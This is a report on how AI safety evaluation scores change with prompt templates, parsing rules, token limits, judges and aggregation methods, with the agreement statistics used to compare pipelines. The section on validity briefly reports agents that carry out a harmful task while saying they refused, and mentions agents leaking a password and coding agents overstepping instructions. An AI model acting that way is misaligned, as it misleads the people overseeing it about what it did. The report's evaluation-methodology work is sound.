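# Stability and reproducibility of AI safety evaluation scores when the scoring pipeline changes

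## How an evaluation score is produced and what makes it reproducible

An AI safety evaluation is a test that scores an AI system's behaviour, for example by the share of harmful requests it refuses or the share of hacking tasks it completes. Developers and governments use these scores to compare systems and to decide whether a system needs more precautions. Most scores are produced in several steps. Software formats a question, the system under test (the *evaluated model*) writes an answer, more software trims the answer and searches it for a result, and a second AI model often does the grading. There is usually more than one defensible way to do each step. This report is about how much a score changes when someone changes one of the steps, or runs the same test again without changing anything.

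The AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran into this problem in October and November 2024, when they tested Meta's openly downloadable Llama-3.1 405B. They described what happened in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to check whether a model invents answers; and MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to tell current models apart, but their aim was to learn about the process of joint testing.

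| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | no examples, prescriptive instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, yet their results were the furthest apart, by 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to output parsing (how the software finds the final answer in the model's text) and token limits (how many word fragments the model may write). The limit can cut off a model that reasons first before it reaches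 its answer, and a parser that expects the answer in one form may miss a correct answer in another. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2. Llama had not changed, so about six points of the first result were due to the test software.

The SQuAD2.0 results differ by more, even though no team made a mistake. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see the effect, and the US team spent extra time tuning its instructions to the benchmark. F1, the measure in the table, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Only the US institute ran MMMLU, so that benchmark can't be used to compare the teams.

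The institutes concluded that small differences in method can have a large impact, as can the effort a team spends optimising its prompts. They discussed registering experiments in advance, and found it more informative to report a spread of scores across prompting strategies than a single score. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices for the validity and reproducibility of AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

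### One item on its way to a score

Safety tests often lack right answers that a program can check, as GSM8K has, so scoring them takes more steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later exercise by the same network, which tested AI agents (models that can call tools such as a file reader or an email client) for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. In one kind of *item*, or single test case, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password.

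The model receives each item inside a prompt template, text that stays the same for every item. Seah and colleagues told their agents to think step by step, to plan before calling a tool and to reflect on earlier calls. They also adapted questions from older chatbot tests into commands, so that "write instructions to do x" became "do x". They translated the tasks into eight languages, so they had to decide how much of each tool's code to translate. Another evaluator could reasonably have made different choices, and even formatting changes that don't alter the meaning can change scores.

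Next the model generates its response. The evaluator sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token, and decides how hard the model should reason, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards stay on. The pilot's network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that two hosting providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one may limit inputs to a shorter length or store the model's weights at lower numerical precision. The guidance adds that outputs vary even at temperature zero.

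The response then has to end, and software has to extract the part to be graded. A token limit that is too low can distort a score, as it may have done on GSM8K, but the effect depends on the test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes in the cybersecurity half of the agent exercise. Seah and colleagues gave the grader the agent's whole trajectory: the task, each tool call with the reasoning before it and the result after it, and the closing message. If they had kept only the closing message, the grader would have had no evidence of a leak when an agent posted the password and then reported only that the tweets were up.

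The *scorer* turns the model's output into a verdict or a number. It may be a simple parsing rule, a trained classifier, or a *judge*, which is a language model prompted to do the grading. Seah and colleagues used two judges and had human annotators check them. Under their rules, an agent passes the tweet item if it finishes the job without harm or stops to ask the user. It fails if it leaks the password, and also if it flatly refuses, because the request was innocent. For a malicious request, only refusal passes. The verdict on a refusal therefore depends on how the evaluator categorized the task.

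The rules are also ambiguous about technical failures. An agent that cannot use its tools fails the tweet item, but annotators could mark a response "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to assess. A crashed tool call could plausibly be scored as a failure or as NA. The judges had no NA option, and they disagreed with the human annotators on roughly a quarter of the tasks.

An evaluation score depends on whether NA cases are counted in the average. Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as the number of tasks that humans marked "pass" divided by the total number of tasks. Read literally, this keeps NA cases in the denominator, but they exclude those cases when calculating the rate of disagreement between judges and humans. Either convention is defensible. In an invented example of 100 tasks with 45 passes and 10 NAs, the pass rate is 45% if the NAs are included and 50% if they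 are excluded.

Finally, the evaluator compares the score with a threshold or with another model's score. The five points just described could decide whether a score meets a threshold. In the agent exercise, the best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. An error of the size that Singapore found would be too small to erase that gap, but large enough to erase a gap of three points.

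A complete set of these choices is a *configuration*. Three defensible options at each of five stages make 243 configurations, and a published score commonly comes from one of them. The network therefore advises evaluators to keep full logs for both the evaluated model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting. The three institutes could find their GSM8K discrepancy because they had such records to compare.

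### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes two kinds of precision that the 2024 pilot tends to treat as one. Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, a reference work of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines both kinds. *Repeatability* is the precision achieved when the same operators repeat a measurement within a short time, using the same procedure and measuring system in the same place (JCGM, *repeatability condition of measurement*). *Reproducibility* is the precision achieved when conditions such as the location, operators or measuring system differ (JCGM, *measurement reproducibility*). According to a note to that definition, the changed and unchanged conditions should be stated to the extent practical. Chemists sometimes call reproducibility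 "between-laboratory precision" (IUPAC, *measurement reproducibility*), which describes the 2024 pilot well because it involved three laboratories and one model.

Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, applied these definitions to machine learning. She treats each measurement as a value obtained for one object under a list of conditions, such as the code, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), the software environment, the test data and the team. The spread of the results shows repeatability if every condition stays the same, and reproducibility if at least one differs. Belz recommends measuring repeatability first, because results vary even when no condition changes, and only the spread beyond that baseline estimates the effect of a change.

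Her main example shows how hard it is to keep conditions constant. Several teams had tried to reproduce the published score of a program that grades essays by language learners. The original paper reported 0.726 on a scale with a maximum of 1. With the seven scores from later attempts, the results range from 0.680 to 0.732. Four of the eight scores came from conditions as close to identical as the teams could manage, and those ranged from 0.680 to 0.726. In much of the field, an improvement of that size would be considered impressive. One researcher ran the original code with the original seed on a Mac and got 0.680, then ran it inside a packaged software environment and got 0.722. Because the environment changed, this is a reproducibility result with a known cause, but anyone who had left the environment off the list of conditions would have called it poor repeatability.

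Machine-learning writers use "reproducibility" and related terms inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists eight closely related terms, "often with conflicting meaning". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A result now counts as reproduced if another team obtains it with the original team's materials, and as replicated if the other team builds its materials independently, so the same badge means different things on a 2019 paper and a 2021 paper. Metrologists call both cases reproducibility and distinguish them by which conditions changed. That usage suits evaluation scores better, because calling a score "reproducible" tells readers very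 little without a qualifier such as "across judges" or "across prompt templates".

### Verdicts, averages and rankings

A score can also be stable at one level and unstable at another. The lowest level is the verdict on a single item. If the tweet task passes in one run and fails in the next, that is a *verdict flip*. The next level is the average of the verdicts, such as a pass rate, and the level above that is the ranking of models. A *rank reversal* occurs when two models change places in the ranking.

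An average score can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items on Monday. On Tuesday, it fails 10 of those items and passes 10 that it had failed. The pass rate is 60% on both days, but a fifth of the verdicts have changed. The change in an average therefore gives only the minimum number of changed verdicts. When Singapore's GSM8K score rose from 89.9 to 96.2, at least 63 verdicts in every thousand must have changed, assuming both figures cover the same problems.

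Average scores can change without changing the rankings. A stricter judge might lower every model's score by eight points and leave their order the same. This wouldn't matter to a company choosing between two models, but it would be serious for a regulator with a fixed threshold. When models have similar scores, rankings can change even if the averages barely move. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, begins with a hypothetical team that ranks ten models. The next day, a colleague reruns the evaluation with a slightly different template, a different seed and different annotators, and the top two models swap places.

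Models can also respond differently to the same change of setting. In the cybersecurity tests of the agent exercise, one model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose while the other's hardly changed, so the gap between them depended on a setting that evaluators may choose by habit. Whether the individual verdicts or the average score must be stable depends on how the results are used. An engineer who collects failures to train them away needs the individual verdicts to be stable, and a steady average is of little help.

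### Stable scores that are wrong, and unstable ones that are right

A stable score can still be wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Whether a test measures what its users think it measures is a separate property, called *validity*. In the agent exercise, one of the faults annotators looked for was a mismatch between what an agent said and what it did, such as carrying out a harmful task while stating that it refused. A scorer that searches the closing message for phrases of refusal would pass that agent, and any laboratory that applied the same rule to the same transcript would get the same wrong result every time.

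Two scores can disagree because they measure different things, even if neither is wrong. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 3 of 10 attempts at the same item. The mean across attempts is 0.3, which measures how often the model misbehaves. Under a majority vote, which measures what the model usually does, the item counts as safe. It counts as unsafe under a rule that checks whether any attempt produced harm, which measures whether someone willing to try ten times would get a harmful answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the method of aggregation "affects what is being measured", and asks evaluators to choose it with the intended quantity in mind.

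Under the guidance, scoring criteria and graders should stay the same across models, since otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in grading. Prompts need not always stay the same. If the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, a prompt that suits it badly gives little information, so the evaluator may have to adapt the wording to each model. The models' scores then no longer come from identical conditions.

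This also explains why the institutes handled their two disagreements in 2024 differently. On GSM8K, the teams meant to measure the same thing, so Singapore replaced its number once they found the fault. They kept both SQuAD2.0 scores because the UK's 73.3 describes Llama under plain instructions, while the US figure of 82.7 describes it after somebody had worked on the prompt. A reader who wants to know how the model performs on SQuAD2.0 has to decide which of those conditions they are interested in.

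## Statistics for comparing scores across pipeline variants

The three institutes' SQuAD2.0 scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The simplest measure of their spread is the range, the highest score minus the lowest, which is 9.4 points. The standard deviation, which uses every score, is 4.7 points. Calculating it means squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of scores, and taking the square root.

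Adding a configuration can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range over four configurations isn't comparable with a range over 48. The standard deviation doesn't automatically grow in this way, though three scores give only a rough estimate of it. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) divides the range by the mean score and warns that this ratio becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. Safety scores are often close to zero. If a model's rate of harmful answers runs from 0.5% to 1.5% across configurations, with a mean of 1%, the ratio is 1. If the evaluator counts harmless answers instead, the same data give a ratio of about 0.01.

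Li and colleagues define the compliance flip rate as the share of pairs of configurations in which a model passes under one and fails under the other. It shows whether the spread in scores affects a regulator's decision, which the range and standard deviation do not. If the pass mark on SQuAD2.0 were 75, for example, Llama would fail in the UK's configuration and pass in the other two, so two of the three possible pairs of institutes would disagree. The formula is 2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p), where n is the number of configurations and p is the fraction in which the model passes. The rate depends on which side of the pass mark the scores fall, so it can be high when the range is tiny and zero when the range is large.

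### Comparing rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models. It equals the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if two adjacent models swap places, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. With only three models, the same swap gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A swap at the top lowers tau as much as a swap at the bottom, although a buyer may only care about first place.

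An evaluator may instead want to know whether model A beats model B regardless of the configuration. Li and colleagues introduced a measure of rank reversal in an experiment on three small open-weight models. The measure is min(N+, N−)/C, where N+ is the number of configurations in which A scores above B, N− is the number in which A scores below B, and C is the total number of configurations. Their highest result was 0.479, for one pair of models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This means that the less common ranking appeared in 23 of the 48 configurations.

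The measure cannot exceed 0.5, because N+ and N− add up to at most C. A comparison with a value of 0.479 is therefore almost as unstable as possible. With four configurations, a two-two split reaches the maximum, and Li and colleagues take such a result as proof that a reversal exists but not as an estimate of how common reversals are. Ties can also make the measure misleadingly low, because they count towards C but not towards N+ or N−. If A leads in 10 configurations, B leads in 10 and the models tie in 28, the measure is only 0.21, although the configurations that separate the models split evenly.

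The formula uses only the sign of each difference, not its size. Suppose A leads by 20 points in 25 configurations and trails by a third of a point in the other 23. The result is 0.479, the same as if A trailed by 20 points in those 23. On a test of 300 items, a third of a point is one item, which an ordinary rerun might change. Reports that use this measure should therefore also give the score differences.

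### Agreement on individual verdicts

The *verdict-flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict differs between two runs or configurations. Percent agreement is 100% minus that rate. Some verdicts flip even when nothing changes, so Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) subtract those flips in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judges read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then return "safe" or "unsafe". They ran the identical prompt three times, averaged the flip rate across the three pairs of runs, and subtracted that average from the flip rate after rewording the policy. This applies Belz's repeatability baseline to verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest raw flip rates of the judges under rewordings that kept the policy's meaning, but the smallest excess over its own rerun flip rate.

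*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines "flip rate" differently, as the share of a question's trials that differ from the most common verdict. Yagubyan asked judges 50 times per question which of two answers was better. If 40 trials favour one answer and 10 the other, the flip rate is 20%, but two trials drawn at random disagree 33% of the time. The flip rate reached 56% on one question, which is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

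Percent agreement gives a lot of credit for easy cases. Suppose two pipelines score the same 100 responses:

| | Pipeline B: unsafe | Pipeline B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Pipeline A: safe | 5 | 85 |

Both pipelines report 10% unsafe, so the range of their scores is zero, and they agree on 90 of the 100 responses. But two pipelines that each flagged 10% of responses at random would agree 82% of the time: both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the expected chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

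kappa = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Each pipeline passes half of the responses that the other flags, but neither the matching 10% scores nor the 90% agreement shows this on its own.

Weng and colleagues rearrange the formula as kappa = 1 − flip rate/(1 − chance agreement), which here is 1 − 0.10/0.18. If the share of unsafe verdicts is fixed, kappa therefore contains no information beyond the flip rate. It also doesn't account for flips that would have happened on a rerun. Researchers also label kappa values differently. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) describes 0.66 as substantial agreement, while *AdversaBench* (2026) describes 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

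Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two scorers. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends Fleiss's kappa for larger groups and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing. On ordered scales, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between 1 and 2 less than one between 1 and 5.

### When unsafe responses are rare

In each row below, two pipelines disagree on 10 responses out of 100. Only the number of responses they flag changes.

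| Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

As unsafe verdicts become rarer, chance agreement approaches 100% and kappa falls, even if percent agreement stays the same. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990. Conversely, Yagubyan's two judges agreed on only 76% of questions but had a kappa of 0.51, higher than the 0.44 in the example, because chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the questions.

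Evaluators disagree about how to treat kappa when one verdict dominates. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their instructions, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between a judge and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, and attributes the low values largely to the formula. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) handles skewed data with PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa, because they correct for less chance agreement when one verdict dominates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa for verdicts expected to be mostly negative, describing it as robust to the imbalance.

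In the last row of the table, PABAK (0.80) and AC1 (0.89) are high even though the two pipelines flagged none of the same responses. If the purpose of the test is to find unsafe responses, the kappa of −0.05 describes the result better. The slightly negative kappa values in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* may also mean that the judge and annotators flagged almost none of the same cases.

The stronger objection to kappa is that a few responses can determine its value. Suppose each pipeline flags two responses out of 100. If they flag the same two, kappa is 1. If they share only one, it's 0.49, and if they share none, it's −0.02. Readers can't conclude much from kappa when one response can change it by about 0.5. Printing the four counts, as in the first table, shows how many cases the result depends on. Another remedy is to include more unsafe responses in the test set. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity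 of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) used roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs. Kappa is more stable on such a set, but it then measures agreement on a mix of responses that may never occur in use.

### Intraclass correlation

For numeric scores, such as a harm rating from 0 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, it is the variance between responses divided by the total variance, which also includes the variance among repeated scores of the same response. An ICC of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance comes from real differences between the responses and 20% from the scoring.

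The ICC is lower when unsafe responses are rare because there is less variance between items. Suppose a judge's repeated scores for the same response have a variance of 1. On a test set where the responses' average scores have a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. On a set where nearly every response is harmless and that variance is 0.25, the ICC is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, even though the judge is equally noisy. With yes-or-no verdicts, the ICC behaves much like kappa. If "unsafe" is coded as 1 and "safe" as 0, the 100-response example has an ICC of 0.44 as well.

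The ICC has several versions, which can give very different values for the same data. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) distinguishes consistency, which ignores a constant difference between scorers, from absolute agreement, which penalizes it. If one judge gives five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.83. Consistency is enough for ranking the responses, but applying a fixed threshold requires absolute agreement.

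ICCs also differ in whether they describe one scorer or the average of several. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports an ICC of 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of its 15 experts, who rated simulated counselling sessions. The gap follows from the Spearman–Brown formula. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.79 when r = 0.20 and k = 15. But only eight to ten of the 15 experts rated each session, and for panels of that size the formula gives about 0.67 to 0.71.

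### KR-20 and the set of responses

The ICC's dependence on the test set has a counterpart in KR-20, an internal-consistency statistic that evaluators have begun to borrow from educational testing. Suppose a judge checks every response against a list of K yes-or-no elements and adds up the points. The formula is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p)/s²)

where p is the share of responses credited with a given element, the sum runs over all K elements, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the elements are unrelated, s² is about equal to the sum and KR-20 is near zero. If responses that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises towards 1. It needs only one run and no correct answers to compare with, so it is cheap, and it's tempting to read the result as the judge's reliability.

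*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) argues that this reading is wrong. Zhu assembled 210 answers to science questions from prepared sentences, and so knew which of ten checklist elements each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs could be parsed in full. The judge got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the true labels, so an error-free scorer would also have had a KR-20 of 0.52.

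The two figures are close partly by luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered within questions and responses, which raised it again. The 180 responses come from only 13 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.07. The comparison doesn't prove that a judge's errors leave KR-20 unchanged, and Zhu doesn't claim that it does.

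Zhu's simulations are better evidence for the general point. With the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the simulated responses became more varied in quality. KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate on one set, and 0.457 for a judge with twice that error rate on a more varied set. Large errors lowered KR-20, but nobody could have worked out the error rate from KR-20 alone.

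Zhu makes a related objection to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026). They divide the estimated variance in response quality by that variance plus the uncertainty of the estimates, require a ratio above 0.7, and interpret a low one as a fundamental limitation of the judge. But a good judge can get a low ratio when the responses are of similar quality. They separately measure consistency across variants of the judge's prompt, which does provide information about the judge.

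Describing a judge's behavior directly requires verified labels or deliberate changes to its instructions. Checked against the labels in Zhu's data, the judge credited 10.4% of the elements that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. KR-20 did not reveal this leniency, which matters a good deal if the judge's score decides whether a response passes. The experiment used one judge on an artificial and fairly easy task, so these error rates may not carry over to other judges. The objection to KR-20 still applies to them, because the formula has no term for the scorer.

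| Question | Measure | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| How far does a model's score move across configurations? | Range and standard deviation | Number of configurations |
| Would the model still meet the threshold? | Compliance flip rate | Threshold and all scores |
| Do two configurations rank many models alike? | Kendall's tau | Which models changed places |
| Does A beat B in every configuration? | min(N+, N−)/C | Score gaps and ties |
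| Does a pipeline change alter verdicts? | Verdict-flip rate minus rerun flips | Number of reruns |
| Do two scorers flag the same responses? | Cohen's kappa | The four counts |
| Do numeric scores agree? | ICC | Version used and spread of the items |
| Do checklist elements rank responses consistently? | KR-20 | KR-20 on verified labels |
| How often is the scorer wrong, and in which direction? | False-accept and false-reject rates | Source of the labels |

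## Prompt wording, answer format and answer extraction

Evaluators have to write some text around each benchmark question, and there is no standard text, even for a plain multiple-choice test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public software packages that administer GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. Two use almost the same instructions, but one adds "Think step by step before answering". Both require a last line that reads "Answer:" followed by a letter, while another package requires only the final answer as one of four letters. The four packages' default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

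A prompt template can affect a score by changing the model's answer, for instance by letting the model reason first, or by changing only the answer's format so that the parser misses it.

Worked examples show the model what form its answer should take, which can help the software find the answer, but they also make the prompt longer. Li and colleagues found that this caused a fault when they reviewed the code behind *SafetyRepro*, the study that introduced the rank-reversal measure. The study's software kept at most 2,048 tokens of each prompt and cut any surplus from the end, where the test question was. When a prompt included several worked examples, the software sometimes cut the whole question, and the model answered without seeing it. After they fixed this and seven other faults, the average score hardly changed, but one score moved by 51 points.

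The evaluator also decides whether to include the answer options in the prompt. Options let a model choose a right answer that it might not have produced unaided, but they also expose it to wrong answers. Without options, the model answers in its own words, and grading usually requires a judge instead of a simple rule.

Scores can also depend on the rule used to extract the answer from a response. If a model writes, "Many people would pick A, but it's B," a rule that takes the first option letter returns A, one that takes the last returns B, and one that searches for "Answer:" returns nothing. Li and colleagues' first extractor for yes-or-no answers searched only the first 64 to 96 characters of a response, so it could miss an answer that followed a long introduction. The repaired version takes the last explicit answer in the whole response.

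### Reading an answer or comparing probabilities

Software can also grade a multiple-choice item without letting the model write anything. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator can look up the probability of each option and count the most probable one as the model's choice. This can give a different result from parsing, as in this invented item:

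> Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?
> (A) Yes
> (B) No, studies have found no link

When the model writes a full answer, it begins with "There is no good evidence for this" and ends with "Answer: B". A parser extracts the B, and the item counts as correct. Suppose the software instead compares the probabilities the model gives to A and B as its first word. The model gives A 5% and B 3%, and the other 92% goes to different openings, mostly "There". The software records A because it is more probable than B, and the item counts as wrong.

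Neither program has a bug. Parsing measures the answer a user would read, while the comparison measures the model's preference between two openings it would rarely have used. The comparison needs no parser, but its score doesn't reflect any reasoning the model would have written before answering.

Comparing the full text of the options instead of their letters can change the result again. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer options tend to score lower. For example, if option A is "Yes" and option B is a longer answer that begins with "No", the model might give "Yes" a probability of 4%, "No" a probability of 10%, and the rest of option B a probability of 20% after "No". Option B then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, which is lower than option A's 4%, even though "No" was the more probable first word.

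On real items, Li and colleagues kept the model, template and examples fixed and switched only between parsing and comparing probabilities. The TruthfulQA score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, changed by as much as 46.8 points.

### Three small models in 48 configurations

That result comes from a grid of 612 scores. Li and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks. They wrote four templates: a bare question, one that tells the model to be a careful and honest assistant, a detailed instruction, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. They used zero, three or five worked examples, and generated text by always taking the most probable token or by sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7.

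These choices make 36 configurations in which a parser reads the written answer. Comparing probabilities involves no sampling, so it adds only 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs works only with probabilities, so it has only those 12. The other four benchmarks have all 48, which makes 204 scores per model, or 612 for three models.

A pair of models' rank-reversal value is the share of configurations that reverse the pair's more common order. The table gives the highest value for any pair and how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred.

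| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest rank-reversal value | Orders seen | Without the less standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.479 | 5 | 0.407, 4 orders |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.438 | 4 | 0.407, 3 orders |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 0.354 | 5 | 0.444, 4 orders |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 0.292 | 6 | 0.333, 5 orders |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.250 | 3 | 0, 2 orders |

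Every benchmark has at least one pair of models whose order depends on the configuration. On XSTest, an evaluator could get any order of the models by choosing the configuration.

The last column leaves out the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7, because neither is a default for these benchmarks. The instability remains on four of the five benchmarks. On XSTest, the sixth order disappears. The temperature of 0.7 produces that order, since all six remain when only the step-by-step template is dropped.

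In one large reversal, Yi led TruthfulQA by at least 15 points when a parser extracted the answers but came last when the software compared probabilities. Both results used the bare template, no worked examples and no sampling. Qwen's TruthfulQA score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across the whole grid of settings.

Part of this spread probably comes from configurations that hardly worked. Each of the three models has a lowest score of 50.5% on both ToxiGen and XSTest, about what a model would get by giving the same answer to every item on a balanced two-choice test. The parser also failed more often with the step-by-step template. It found an answer in 88% of ToxiGen responses on average, and in only 48% in the worst configuration. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the count after excluding configurations in which less than 95% of a model's answers were readable. XSTest still showed all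 six possible rankings of the models, and the highest value on TruthfulQA stayed at 0.479.

A more serious objection is that the grid mixes two measurements. If parsing and comparing probabilities measure different things, a model that wins on one and loses on the other isn't unstable, any more than an athlete who wins the sprint and loses the marathon. The results for each scoring method show how far this goes:

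| Benchmark | Parsed answers only (36) | Probabilities only (12) | Both (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.361, 4 orders | 0, 1 order | 0.479, 5 orders |
| BBQ | 0.250, 3 orders | 0.083, 2 orders | 0.438, 4 orders |
| ToxiGen | 0.361, 5 orders | 0.417, 3 orders | 0.354, 5 orders |
| XSTest | 0.361, 6 orders | 0.167, 3 orders | 0.292, 6 orders |

The objection is partly right about TruthfulQA and BBQ, where the values fall once the scoring method is fixed. On TruthfulQA, the models finished in the same order in all 12 configurations that compared probabilities, so 0.479 overstates how much the order changes within one kind of measurement. The value for parsed answers alone is still 0.361, since 13 of 36 configurations contradicted the usual order of some pair of models. The objection is wrong about ToxiGen and XSTest, where parsed answers alone are at least as unstable as the full grid.

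The table can't establish that comparing probabilities is steadier than parsing answers, even though the TruthfulQA row suggests it. The parsed answers include two sampling temperatures that the probability method doesn't use, and they cover three times as many configurations in which something could change. The ToxiGen results also suggest the opposite.

### One benchmark in three packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B through three widely used packages with the same nominal settings: no worked examples, no sampling, 300 items and the same seed. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in Stanford's HELM and 67.7% in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only HELM and Inspect include, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a difference of 22.7 points.

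These gaps do not isolate the effect of package choice. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, as in the second version of the knuckles example. Inspect compares the letters A to D, and HELM ranks the options after joining them to the question. The packages also wrap the question in different text, and each draws its own 300 items.

The different items can't account for much of the gap, because two independent draws of 300 would rarely differ by more than about 8 points by chance. The rest must come from how the packages define the task, but separating the effects of prompt, options and scoring would require rewriting the task inside each package. The description "TruthfulQA, no worked examples, no sampling" doesn't identify a test, so a report also has to name the package and its version.

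### How far the SafetyRepro results reach

The models in the grid are all small and ran with weights stored at 4-bit precision, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. Li and colleagues measured 54 of the scores again with 16-bit weights, but only in configurations with no sampling and no worked examples. Half of the scores changed by less than about 1.7 points, though one changed by 20.7, and the order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons.

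The grid also uses one fixed set of items per benchmark, 292 for BBQ and 295 for each of the others. A check on TruthfulQA used three subsets, each with 80% of the items, and four configurations. No two models reversed order, although two tied once. The other benchmarks had no such check.

Model size mattered more when Li and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with its 32-billion-parameter version in the same four configurations. With the larger model, the range of scores shrank from 21.7 to 3.7 points on ToxiGen and from 34.6 to 6.8 on XSTest, but it grew from 49.4 to 63.1 on TruthfulQA and barely changed on BBQ. Yi and its 34-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern. Two of the four configurations parse answers and two compare probabilities, so the wide ranges that remain on TruthfulQA and BBQ may largely reflect the difference between those methods. The figure of 0.479 shouldn't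 be read as the chance that a published ranking of large models is wrong, because Li and colleagues chose the configurations by hand and nobody knows how often evaluators use each one.

### The same items with and without options

Two of the four *SafetyRepro* templates, as printed in the study's appendix, have a slot for the answer options, and the other two have only a question slot. Changing the template may therefore have changed the answer format too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) varied the format deliberately, using larger and newer models.

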